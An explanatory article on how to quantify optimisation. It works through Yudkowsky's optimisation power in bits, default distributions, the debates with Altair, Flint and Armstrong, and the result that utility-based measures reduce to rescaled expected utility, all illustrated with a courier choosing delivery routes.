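# Measuring how well a process optimises an objective, and comparing it with the best possible outcome

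## What has to be specified before optimisation can be measured

In mathematics, optimisation means finding the best of a set of alternatives according to a given objective. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) describes it as vital in economics, engineering, machine learning and operations research. People also use the word for things that nobody set up as a mathematical problem, as when they say that evolution has optimised the eye or that markets optimise the use of steel. Measuring optimisation means putting a number on such a claim, to show how far the process got and how far it fell short of the best possible result.

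Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, notes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) suggests that past disputes over whether organisms are optimal may have come from confused or ambiguous terms. Some of the confusion starts before any mathematics, because the phrase "is optimised" leaves so much unspecified.

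### An objective, an outcome space, a baseline and an optimum

Suppose that a courier has one parcel to deliver and can choose among eight routes.

| Route | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 30 | 32 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 90 |

The courier takes route B and arrives after 32 minutes. A colleague says the route is optimised. Nobody can check this claim until the colleague specifies four things.

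The remark needs an objective, which is the quantity or ranking of outcomes used to judge the process, whether or not anyone intends it. Travel time is the obvious choice here, but a courier who pays for the petrol might rank the same routes differently. The remark also needs an outcome space, the set of outcomes that count as possible. Limiting the space to eight routes is a choice that excludes cycling or waiting until the rush hour ends. It needs a baseline to compare with the 32 minutes, such as a route picked at random or the route the courier drove last week. It also needs an optimum, the best outcome in the space, which is the 30-minute route.

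Textbook optimisation already requires most of this. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, break a standard problem into decision variables (the things one can choose), an objective and constraints, and show how much judgement goes into each. In one of their examples, a logistics company plans delivery routes on the assumption that a truck always gets the same miles per gallon. The company then doesn't have to measure the effects of speed, traffic lights and fuel grade, but the resulting route is best only to the extent that the assumption holds. *Rethinking Optimization* adds the scope of the problem, the solution space and the metrics for evaluating a solution to this list.

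Neither list includes a baseline, which is needed to measure optimisation but not to do it. Someone who only wants the fastest route can compare the eight travel times and pick the smallest. Judging how remarkable the courier's 32 minutes were also requires knowing how long couriers take when they are not looking for a fast route.

The choice of outcome space can also distort a measurement. Suppose a computer program only sets a stored number to zero. If the number can take 256 values, the program achieves one of 256 possible outcomes. If the number is stored in 32 bits, the program achieves one of more than four billion, although it is no more capable.

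Published claims differ in how much they specify. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) write that living systems, in a number of examples, approach fundamental physical limits to their performance and are in this sense close to optimal. They judge performance by how well the organism does a task essential for its survival. A claim of this form specifies an objective (doing the task well) and an optimum (the physical limit) but no baseline, so it leaves open how unusual such performance would be without selection.

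### Rankings, amounts and probabilities

Objectives can contain more or less information. A preference ordering contains only a ranking, which tells us which of any two outcomes is better or whether they tie. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* also requires the ranking to be consistent, so if one outcome ranks below a second and the second below a third, the first must also rank below the third. The word "preference" is a convention and doesn't imply feelings. For example, a ball rolling downhill moves along an ordering by height.

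The requirement that any two outcomes be comparable can fail when the objective has more than one component. If the courier cares about both time and fuel, one route may be quicker while another uses less fuel, and neither is better until someone decides how many minutes a litre of fuel is worth. Biologists often face the same problem when components of fitness (an organism's expected contribution to later generations) trade off against each other. They can call an outcome Pareto optimal if no alternative improves one component without worsening another, but many outcomes can be Pareto optimal at once, so this does not produce a single ranking. Alex Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization*, which sets out a general theory of the subject, excludes incomparable outcomes because his framework requires knowing, for every outcome, whether the process has moved past it in the ranking.

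A utility function specifies how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose two dispatchers both prefer faster deliveries. One values every minute equally. The other has a customer who leaves after 35 minutes, so the step from 32 minutes to 40 matters far more to her than the step from 60 to 90. They rank all eight routes in the same order but disagree about how much better one route is than another. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales, so the first dispatcher can count minutes saved against either a 90-minute trip or a 60-minute one. Stretching some gaps between utilities more than others does make a difference, even though it preserves the ordering.

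Scientists sometimes write down numbers when they have only an ordering. *Modelling optimal behavioural strategies in structured populations* (2019) defines evolutionary fitness as any function that preserves the ranking of strategies under selection, and notes that any increasing function of a fitness works equally well. The size of the gap between two fitness values defined this way therefore means nothing by itself.

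The last thing to specify is a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 1 among the outcomes. The most important one for measurement is the default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the process under study were absent or idle. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows it to be interpreted as beliefs about what happens if one does not act, or under some default action. If the courier would otherwise have rolled an eight-sided die to choose a route, each route has probability one eighth. If couriers in that town mostly follow the signposts along the 45-minute road, that road has most of the probability.

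Altair shows how much freedom this leaves, using the example of a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. An observer could treat every position in the space containing both planets as equally likely. She could also consider only the outcomes that release the energy in the rocket's fuel, or only the orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The more she assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes. Altair concludes that there is not always an objectively correct choice, and that the measurement depends on what one wants to measure against.

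### Four questions in one claim

Once we have an ordering, a utility function and a default distribution, we can see that the remark about the courier conflates four questions.

To tell whether the outcome is better than chance would give, we need the ranking of the routes and the default distribution. We add up the default probabilities of all routes at least as good as the one taken, which here are only the 30-minute and 32-minute routes. The sum doesn't depend on exactly how long the slower routes take, so it would be the same if route H took a week. Optimisation power expresses this probability in bits.

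The colleague may instead have meant that the courier captured most of the attainable gain. Measuring this depends on the size of the differences between times and on the baseline from which gain is counted. The courier finished two minutes behind the optimum, which is a small shortfall compared with the 60 minutes between the best and worst routes. If any sensible driver would have managed 40 minutes, only ten minutes were available to gain, and the same shortfall is proportionally larger. Normalised scores place the result on a scale between a baseline and the optimum.

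The table doesn't show how much of the result the courier caused. A navigation app may have already selected route B, with the courier merely following it. Or a colleague who always drives route A might otherwise have made the delivery, in which case the courier's involvement made it two minutes slower, even though the trip was faster than six of the eight routes. Measuring the courier's effect requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the process or action being assessed. Altair addresses a version of this problem in a companion piece, *Draft the optimization toolbox*. Because some systems climb an ordering by default, he proposes subtracting the average climb over a range of starting conditions from the observed climb. This removes what the system does in general, but it would not by itself identify what a particular courier contributed.

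Finally, the process may not be directed at this objective at all. The courier may have taken route B because it passes a bakery. A single trip cannot show which objective the courier had, since every outcome is the best one for some objective. The 90-minute route, for example, is ideal for anyone who wants to spend time driving. Dovetail counts such trivial targets among the difficult cases for a definition, but not as a serious threat. To identify the objective, one needs to know what the courier does when conditions change, for instance whether the courier takes route A or heads for another bakery when route B is closed.

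Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty in *Measuring optimization power* (2008), asking how one could know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking pattern produced by 30 coin flips. He answers that attributing a goal is justified only if it improves predictions more than it complicates the description. Methods for inferring objectives from behaviour are attempts to make that test precise.

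### Outcomes that rank high and processes that reach them

"Optimised" can describe an outcome that ranks high, or a process that tends towards high-ranking outcomes and keeps doing so when disturbed. The main definitions differ in which of these they start from.

Yudkowsky measures optimisation from the outcome, by how small a target the process hit, given an ordering and a measure of the outcome space. Altair builds on this, and informally describes optimisation as occurring when "the state moves up an ordering over time", where a state is the complete condition of a system at one moment. The rank of a state does not depend on what will follow from it. For example, if the ordering ranks states by whether samples are on Earth, samples sitting safely in the rocket before launch rank no higher than samples destroyed in an explosion.

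Alex Flint starts from the process and defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and still does so when perturbed. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still converges on the same answer. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimising system, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. Flint does not require a mind or a separate part that does the optimising. A growing tree qualifies because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch.

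Flint's target set divides outcomes into hits and misses. A reader objected that this cannot describe someone who wants to travel as fast as possible but has no target speed. Flint agreed, but worried that using an ordering of outcomes instead would make the definition too broad, because some ordering fits whatever a system does. Measuring how much a process optimises does require ranking outcomes by success, but a ranking chosen after the event can make any process look successful.

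A ball in a bowl satisfies both definitions. It moves up an ordering that ranks lower positions as better, and it returns to the bottom after a push. Its robustness is narrow, though, because a small barrier would stop it and a cube in its place would not roll at all. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, report the philosopher Ernest Nagel's view that such a ball only looks goal-directed, because, unlike a homing torpedo, it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. Dovetail accepts such simple systems as optimisers but considers agents more interesting.

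A thermostat has something closer to Nagel's mechanism. Its bimetallic strip measures the temperature, and if someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. Tugby's *Teleology* suggests that a thermostat is arguably a goal-directed system. Its target can be changed by turning the dial, a property Flint calls retargetability, whereas changing where a ball settles would require a different bowl. But on a night too cold for the boiler, the house may cool for hours while the thermostat works perfectly. This cooling moves the state down the ordering, and only a comparison with the same house unheated would show what the system contributed.

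The lucky gambler is the opposite case. He bets on one number at a fair roulette wheel with 37 pockets, and the number comes up. His wealth has moved up the ordering, though the chance of this was only one in 37. He also wanted to win, so the objective is really his. But Flint's definition requires a tendency, and the gambler has none, since he would probably lose if he played again. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that intelligence doesn't help at fair roulette, helps a little at blackjack and helps a great deal at chess. Another proposed measuring an optimiser by its average over the outcomes it can be expected to produce, which would give the gambler no credit for his win. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* also guards against luck, because its definition requires a process to move states up the ordering reliably. The courier's single trip of 32 minutes could also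 be luck, and a record of other trips would help to show whether it was.

Natural selection can favour the fitter individuals and still leave a population less fit, even when chance plays no part. In the 1930s the geneticist R. A. Fisher published a theorem that seemed to imply that populations always become better adapted. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (2023) describes later work showing that average fitness can fall, for example when the success of a type depends on how common it is. *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) gives an example in which each individual does better by behaving selfishly. Selection therefore favours selfish individuals, and its direct effect is to raise average fitness. But as selfishness spreads, the social environment gets worse for everyone, and average fitness ends up lower than in the previous generation. Fisher's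 theorem still holds because it covers only the part of the change that selection directly causes.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose work is discussed in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, separates optimality claims about where evolution settles in a constant environment from claims about the direction in which a species is changing. Evidence that selection favours a trait supports a claim about direction, but it does not show that the population has reached, or is even approaching, the best outcome available to it.

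## Optimisation power as the rarity of the outcome

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a single number for how rarely chance would match an outcome such as the courier's 32 minutes. He worked out the details later that year in *Measuring optimization power*.

### From counting outcomes to default probabilities

Two of the eight routes are at least as fast as the one the courier took, counting that route itself, so the share is one quarter. The courier's optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share, which is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. Route A would have scored 3 bits, and route H, the slowest, 0 bits. An outcome that only one in a million would equal or beat scores about 20 bits.

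The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky points out that it would take far more than a trillion random shuffles of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also means that scores for unrelated tasks can be added together. If the courier takes the second-best of eight routes on two separate deliveries, the chance of doing at least as well on both by choosing at random is one in 16, or 4 bits. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found this additivity odd as a measure of a machine. A robot that always solves a small puzzle with eight possible states scores 3 bits after one run and 6 after two, though it is no more capable. The commenter suggested using the expected score per run to describe the robot, and keeping the total as a record of what it did.

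The score does not depend on how far the outcome falls short of the best possible one. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of those atoms would make a vehicle at least as good, so the Corolla's score is enormous. Some other arrangements would make faster, safer and more economical cars, so in his terms the Corolla is optimised but not optimal. Yudkowsky concedes that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

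Plain counting treats every outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses the default distribution instead:

optimisation power of outcome x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the default probability. If the courier would otherwise have rolled an eight-sided die, the answer is still 2 bits. If most drivers follow the signposts and only one delivery in 32 goes by route A or B, the same trip scores 5 bits. If half the drivers in town already use those two routes, it scores 1 bit.

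This version also removes the distortion for the program that sets a stored number to zero. Under plain counting, the program's score rises from 8 bits to 32 as the storage gets larger. If the number would otherwise have been between 0 and 255, with each value equally likely, the program scores 8 bits at both storage sizes, because values that would never have occurred carry no weight.

Only the worst outcome scores zero, so a process that chooses at random still has a positive average score. A courier who rolls a die for every delivery averages about 1.1 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimisation power of an action as the expected score of its outcomes, so even an action that changes nothing usually has positive optimisation power. A score of one or two bits is therefore weak evidence of optimisation on its own. Luck can also produce larger scores. A gambler whose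 number comes up on a 37-pocket roulette wheel scores 5.2 bits for that spin, but the average over many spins is 0.14 bits, because every losing spin scores zero.

### What each further bit costs

Suppose a planner draws 1,000 delivery plans at random from a very large collection, with no ties, and keeps the best. To see how high that plan is likely to rank, imagine drawing one more. Each of the 1,001 plans is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the newcomer beats the plan the planner kept with probability 1/1,001. On average, then, the best of 1,000 lies in about the top 1/1,001 of the collection, which corresponds to 10 bits. (Averaging the scores instead of the shares gives about 10.8 bits, because a few very lucky searches pull the average up.)

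With 2,000 draws the figure is 11 bits, and with 4,000 it is 12. Each doubling of the draws adds about one bit, so 20 bits takes about a million draws and 30 bits about a billion. The returns diminish steeply, since the first thousand draws yield ten bits and the second thousand add only one.

The value of that extra bit depends on the objective. If the quality of the plans is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 1,000 averages 99.90 and the best of 2,000 averages 99.95, so the eleventh bit adds 0.05 points. If a few rare plans are vastly better than the rest, the eleventh bit could add more than the first ten combined.

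A score in bits indicates roughly how many random tries would match the result, but a process that gets feedback along the way can reach it in far fewer. Consider a lock with 20 switches that opens on one setting out of about a million. Someone who tries settings at random needs about a million attempts on average. If each switch clicks when it is in the right position, 20 flips are enough to reach the same 20-bit outcome. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about evolution. Shaking a box of atoms would practically never produce a rabbit, but natural selection keeps useful chance mutations and builds on them for billions of years.

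### Value, effort and difficulty

Stuart Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that the score reflects how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI whose solution was ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, would be nothing to fear, he argued. One commenter replied that in such a case the world doesn't allow much improvement in that direction. Another gave an example in which half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. One bit is enough to reach that level, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. This explains how a much higher score can bring little gain, but Armstrong's objection still holds, because measuring the gain requires a utility function as well as a ranking.

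Two equally easy actions can also get very different scores. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. If we count over all possible worlds, pressing the first button scores vastly more. Measuring against a default distribution partly solves this problem. If the person would otherwise have pressed one of the two at random, the best world already had a probability of one half, so choosing it scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0. The enormous score applies to the whole arrangement, including whoever built the button.

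The same commenter observed that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, even for someone who values it equally in both places. A default distribution can again help by making tacos less probable in the desert. But the commenter replied that finding the correct default then becomes "the entire problem", because it requires knowing what makes some outcomes harder to bring about than others.

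The score also does not measure effort. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an AI whose only goal is to stop a certain coin landing heads on its next flip. The AI can score only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a structure around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, argued that if nobody counts the time and computing used, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option.

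Armstrong replied to Tyler that resources already count indirectly, since a search too slow to finish before its deadline achieves nothing. On this reading, the score applies to a particular system, including its hardware and time limit. Exhaustive search with ten minutes to run is a different system from the same search with ten years. This is coherent, but it means the search method itself has no single score.

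Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, the ability to do so efficiently. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because human engineers need far less time and material. However, a method's score on this measure can change with its budget. Random search gets 10 bits from a thousand draws, or 0.01 bits per draw, and 20 bits from a million, or 0.00002 bits per draw. Reporting both the bits and the budget avoids this problem.

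Shane Legg, who had worked on defining machine intelligence, wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the whole space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Subtraction is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method for the logical problem. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess succeeds equally often at both, a pocket calculator would score as high as a machine that could solve any such formula.

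Yudkowsky replied that how easy or hard a problem feels depends on what the solver already knows. He pointed to a then-recent program that played provably correct checkers from the standard opening position. He argued that the objection implies that perfect play at checkers requires no optimisation power, because the solution is known and mechanical. He considered the program the most powerful optimiser possible for that game, whether or not it was deterministic. He made a similar argument about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine still had to find good moves in every game, so he thought it fair to compare Deep Blue with Kasparov.

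Rarity reflects difficulty best for someone who can only guess and check. Suppose the task is to produce ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code could produce one. Producing ten million digits that encode a pleasant song scores fewer bits, because many more strings qualify, but it seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who submitted random strings and learned only whether they passed. He is right about that case, but most solvers can examine the problem, and rarity doesn't measure how hard it is for them.

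Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, define a problem's difficulty separately, as the smallest sum of program length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of running time among all programs that solve it. The program must also supply a proof that its answer is the best. Without this requirement, hard problems could get a low difficulty because a program could just print the answer.

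One of their examples is to find the x between −1 and 1 that makes 3x² + x largest, to a precision of 0.001. Dividing the range into steps of that size gives about 2,000 options, so finding the best one scores about 11 bits. Calculus avoids trying them all, because the maximum must lie at one end of the range or where the slope is zero. Of those three candidates, x = 1 gives the largest value. If we shrink the steps to a billionth, the score for finding the best option rises to about 31 bits, while the calculus stays the same.

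Alpcan and colleagues prove that difficulty is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, plus a constant and a term for the work of listing the options. If all options are equally likely by default, that logarithm is also the optimisation power of reaching a unique best option. Optimisation power is therefore a rough upper limit on difficulty, and a problem with useful structure can have a difficulty far below it.

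### Whose surprise the score measures

If the score measures how surprising an outcome is, it seems to depend on what the observer knows. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that learning more about how an agent works would then make its results less optimised. An optimisation algorithm would no longer count as an optimiser to a programmer who wrote it and knew where it would end up, and nothing would count as one to someone who knew everything.

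The score uses the surprise an observer would feel "conditional on the hypothesis that there were no optimization processes around", as *Measuring optimization power* puts it, rather than her actual surprise. Suppose a dispatcher has watched the courier for years and knows that he will take route B. She is not surprised when he does, but she can still work out that a driver who rolled a die would arrive within 32 minutes one time in four. Knowing the courier better therefore leaves the score at 2 bits. Learning more about what other drivers do can raise or lower it. For instance, it could rise to 5 bits if she discovers that almost all of them follow the signposts.

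The score still depends partly on the observer, because two dispatchers with different beliefs about those other drivers will score the same trip differently. One critic in the discussion found it strange that a measure of something in the world should rest on probabilities, which describe somebody's beliefs. If the situation repeats, the dispatchers can settle much of their disagreement by sending comparable parcels with drivers who choose their routes at random and recording the times. They have no such record for an event that happens only once, so they must argue about the default distribution.

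### When a high score counts against an optimiser

Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimised events are strong evidence for optimisation processes that produce them. A commenter compared this to a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is involved. Optimisation power is likewise calculated from the default probability of doing at least as well. To weigh the evidence for an optimiser, we need the probability of the exact result that occurred, both with an optimiser and without one. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which we multiply by our prior odds that there was an optimiser.

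Suppose a lock has 100 switches, and we rank its settings by how many switches are right before the first wrong one. Someone finds the lock with the first ten switches right and the eleventh wrong. A random setting has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least this well, so the score is 10 bits. It has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting exactly ten right before the first wrong one. Whether the finding suggests that someone who knew the combination set the switches depends on how much of it that person would have known.

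| What the person knew | Chance of this result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The first ten switches, guessing the rest | 1/2 | 1,024 to 1 in favour |
| The first few switches, with any number from 0 to 100 equally likely | about 1/101 | about 20 to 1 in favour |
| All 100 switches, with one chance in a million of a slip that leaves this setting | 1/1,000,000 | about 490 to 1 against |

The score is 10 bits in every row. If we had put the odds at a thousand to one against someone having known just the first ten switches, they are now about even. But if the only possible intruder knew the whole combination, the finding makes an intruder much less likely. The commenter gave a more extreme example. If we know in advance that any optimiser would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even if chance rarely does as well.

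The commenter conceded that Yudkowsky's inference might work if an optimiser were equally likely to reach any number of bits. The second row comes close to this case. On that assumption, six or more correct switches before the first error are evidence for a person with some knowledge, and five or fewer are evidence against one.

The number of locks examined also matters. An inspector who examines 1,000 locks with randomly set switches has about a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one with the first ten switches right. That lock's 10 bits come from her own search, so the likelihood ratio has to cover every lock she examined, even if she reports only that one.

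## Why a measure in bits cannot easily take account of how much better an outcome is

Optimisation power uses only the ranking of outcomes, not their values. In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), Altair imagines two processes that reach equally valuable outcomes and get the same score in bits. If the better outcomes that one process could have reached are much more valuable than the other's, that process looks less impressive, because it missed more. If its worse outcomes are much less valuable than the other's, it looks more impressive, because it avoided some disasters.

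MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a measure of optimisation that uses utilities and not only a ranking of outcomes. They took Claude Shannon's theory of information as their model. Shannon made the vague idea of information precise by defining the information content of an outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy of a random source as the average information content of its outcomes. The same unit, the bit, applies to a coin toss and a telegram. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended up with a proof that counts against deriving a similar measure of optimisation from utility functions.

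### Two drivers and three outcomes

One example of what goes wrong with the rank-based score has three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, each with a default probability of one third. Suppose these are a lost parcel, a parcel that arrives a day late and a parcel that arrives on time. A cautious driver delivers every parcel a day late, for an expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) of 3. A reckless driver delivers half the parcels on time and loses the rest, for an expected utility of 2.

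By default, two parcels in three arrive no more than a day late, so the cautious driver, who is always a day late, scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, per delivery. An on-time delivery scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and a lost parcel scores zero. The reckless driver delivers half the parcels on time and loses the rest, and so averages 0.79 bits, more than the cautious driver despite serving the customer worse.

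The problem looks worse when we compare both drivers with the default, which has an expected utility of about 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. The cautious driver is better than the default in expected utility and the reckless driver is worse, but their average scores rank the three in the opposite order.

The score can also change abruptly. Suppose the customer minds the delay less and less, so that the value of a late parcel rises gradually from 3 to 4. The score for an on-time delivery stays at 1.58 bits until the two values are equal, then drops by one bit, because late parcels now count as equally good.

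*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an earlier paper by the same authors, tried an obvious fix. It measured utility upwards from the worst outcome and calculated the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. On-time parcels contribute 4/7 of that utility and late parcels 3/7, so an on-time delivery scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits. A late delivery scores zero, because all of the utility comes from deliveries at least that good. The reckless driver therefore still scores higher, with 0.40 bits against zero.

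The repaired score also depends on outcomes that never happen. Suppose someone adds an imaginary catastrophe worth −1,000,000 to the list, with zero probability under the default and under both drivers. The score for an on-time delivery rises from 0.81 to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the deliveries has changed. (The authors describe the effect as making the score arbitrarily low. On their formula it moves up towards the ordinary rank-based score, because next to such a catastrophe a lost parcel looks almost as good as a punctual one.)

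### Six formal conditions and an informal one

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed the conditions a good measure would have to satisfy. Let p be the default distribution, q and r the distributions that two different actions would produce, and u the utility function. E with a subscript is the expected utility under the distribution named in the subscript, and OP(p, q, u) is the amount of optimisation in moving from p to q.

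| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | OP is continuous in p, q and u |
| Indifference to the unit | Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing | OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for α > 0 |
| Indifference to the zero | Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing | OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) |
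| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero | OP(p, q, u) = 0 if E_q(u) = E_p(u) |
| Strict monotonicity | The action with the higher expected utility scores higher | OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) if E_q(u) > E_r(u) |
| Convex-linearity | If a lottery decides between two actions, the score is the weighted average of theirs | OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λ OP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ) OP(p, r, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

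The two kinds of indifference are required because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Convex-linearity is required by analogy with Shannon entropy, which is an average of the information contents of single outcomes. A measure of optimisation is an average of outcome scores exactly when it is convex-linear.

Their last condition, which they left informal, is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure would be weird if, for example, it were sensitive to an imaginary catastrophe. To be interesting, it should lead to insights that are much harder to reach by thinking about utilities directly. Information meets the equivalent condition for probability, but odds do not because they only express a probability in another form.

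The rank-based score satisfies both kinds of indifference because it uses only the ordering, and convex-linearity because it is an average over outcomes. It fails the other three formal conditions, as the examples of the two drivers and the customer's changing attitude to delay show.

### What the conditions leave

The main result, Proposition 1, states that a measure satisfies all six formal conditions only if it is expected utility with a new zero and a new unit. We can write every such measure as

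OP(p, q, u) = [E_q(u) − E_p(u)] / s(p, u)

Here s is a positive number that sets the unit. It may depend on the default distribution and on the utility function, provided that it varies continuously and doubles whenever all the utilities double. (We have to exclude utility functions that value every outcome equally. They leave nothing to improve, and no positive unit can keep doubling and halving with utilities that are all zero.)

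The parcel example shows why. By convex-linearity, an action's score is the probability-weighted average of the scores for getting each outcome for certain, so we need only find the scores of a lost, a late and an on-time parcel. A lottery with a three-quarters chance of an on-time parcel and a one-quarter chance of a lost one has an expected utility of 3, the same as a parcel that is certain to be late. By strict monotonicity, the lottery must score higher than the late parcel if its odds are slightly better than this, and lower if they are slightly worse. At exactly three quarters, the two must therefore tie.

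This puts a late parcel's score three quarters of the way from a lost parcel's score to an on-time parcel's, just as 3 is three quarters of the way from 0 to 4. The same reasoning fixes the relative position of every outcome in any other example. The general proof uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that two sets of numbers that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only in their zero and unit. Unchanged expected utility must score zero, which fixes the zero and leaves only the unit to be chosen.

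The rank-based score puts a late parcel 37 per cent of the way from a lost parcel to an on-time one, but measured by utility it should be 75 per cent. The score depends on how common the outcomes are by default, which need not be related to how valuable they are. The score and the utility agree only by coincidence. For example, if the default lost seven parcels in eight and split the remainder equally between late and on time, the scores would be 0, 3 and 4 bits, the same as the utilities. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued on similar grounds that anyone who wants a measure based on utility should abandon bits altogether, because the default distribution of utilities can have any shape.

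That commenter suggested using the standard deviation of utility under the default as the unit instead. Another commenter had proposed something similar in a 2012 reply to Altair. The standard deviation in the parcel example is 1.70, so the cautious driver scores 0.39 and the reckless driver −0.20. The signs and the order are now right, and an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability doesn't affect the scores. The measure fits Proposition 1 unless the default is certain to give one particular utility, in which case the standard deviation is zero and the score is undefined.

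For a fixed default and utility function, such a measure ranks actions exactly as expected utility does, so it adds nothing new about which action is better. The change of unit allows comparisons between tasks, but these can mislead. A participant in the same discussion imagined two identical agents, one with an easy objective and one with an impossible objective. Any measure of results will give a higher score to the agent with the easy objective, even though the agents are equally capable.

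Proposition 1 does not rule out a good measure. The unit could depend on the default and the utilities in a subtle but illuminating way, and "interesting" has no formal definition that a proof could use. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result moderately strong evidence against finding a measure that meets all seven conditions. They also suggest that the search may be misguided. Shannon's measure was useful because probability doesn't directly measure information, but a utility function may already measure what we wanted to know.

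One reader of *Optimisation Measures* disputed one of its conditions, strict monotonicity, with the example of someone who wants to maximise income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. Strict monotonicity requires the job to score higher because it pays more, although the robbery may be harder to pull off. A participant replied that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation, and that succeeding at something difficult is not very impressive if the person neither enjoys it nor profits much from it. The two want to measure different things. A measure of difficulty would have to give up strict monotonicity, and Proposition 1 does not rule out such a measure.

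Altair defines optimisation by an ordering alone and rejects the use of utility functions in measuring it. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argued that utilities become necessary only when an agent has to choose between lotteries. If the states from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E, the ordering alone does not determine whether an agent should prefer a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D to a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. Someone who accepts this view can keep the rank-based score but has no grounds for preferring the cautious driver to the reckless one, because that is also a choice between lotteries, and the ordering of the three outcomes doesn't determine which is better.

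### Proposals that need a fixed zero or unit

Altair had himself tried to use utilities in 2012. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, on the grounds that optimisers tend to use their gains to make further gains. His tentative answer was to divide the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute size:

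OP = (dE(u)/dt) / |E(u)|

If expected utility is 10 and rising by 1 a day, the score is 0.1 per day. Adding 90 to every utility changes no preferences, but the score falls to 0.01. As expected utility approaches zero, the score can grow without limit. Altair anticipated this difficulty and suggested that utility has a natural zero, because an optimiser with no resources can do nothing. That is plausible for a company or a bacterium, which need resources to operate, but it doesn't identify a zero for a customer's preferences about parcels. Altair also found the absolute value ad hoc. One reader of his proposal preferred the plain rate of change of expected utility, which doesn't depend on where zero is set but doubles when all the utilities double.

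John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility to bits differently. An efficient code gives common outcomes short descriptions, using −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P. Wentworth gives each outcome a made-up probability that grows exponentially with its utility, so better outcomes get shorter descriptions. If the probabilities are proportional to 2 to the power of the utility, they are 1/25 for a lost parcel, 8/25 for a late one and 16/25 for one on time, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by exactly one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length.

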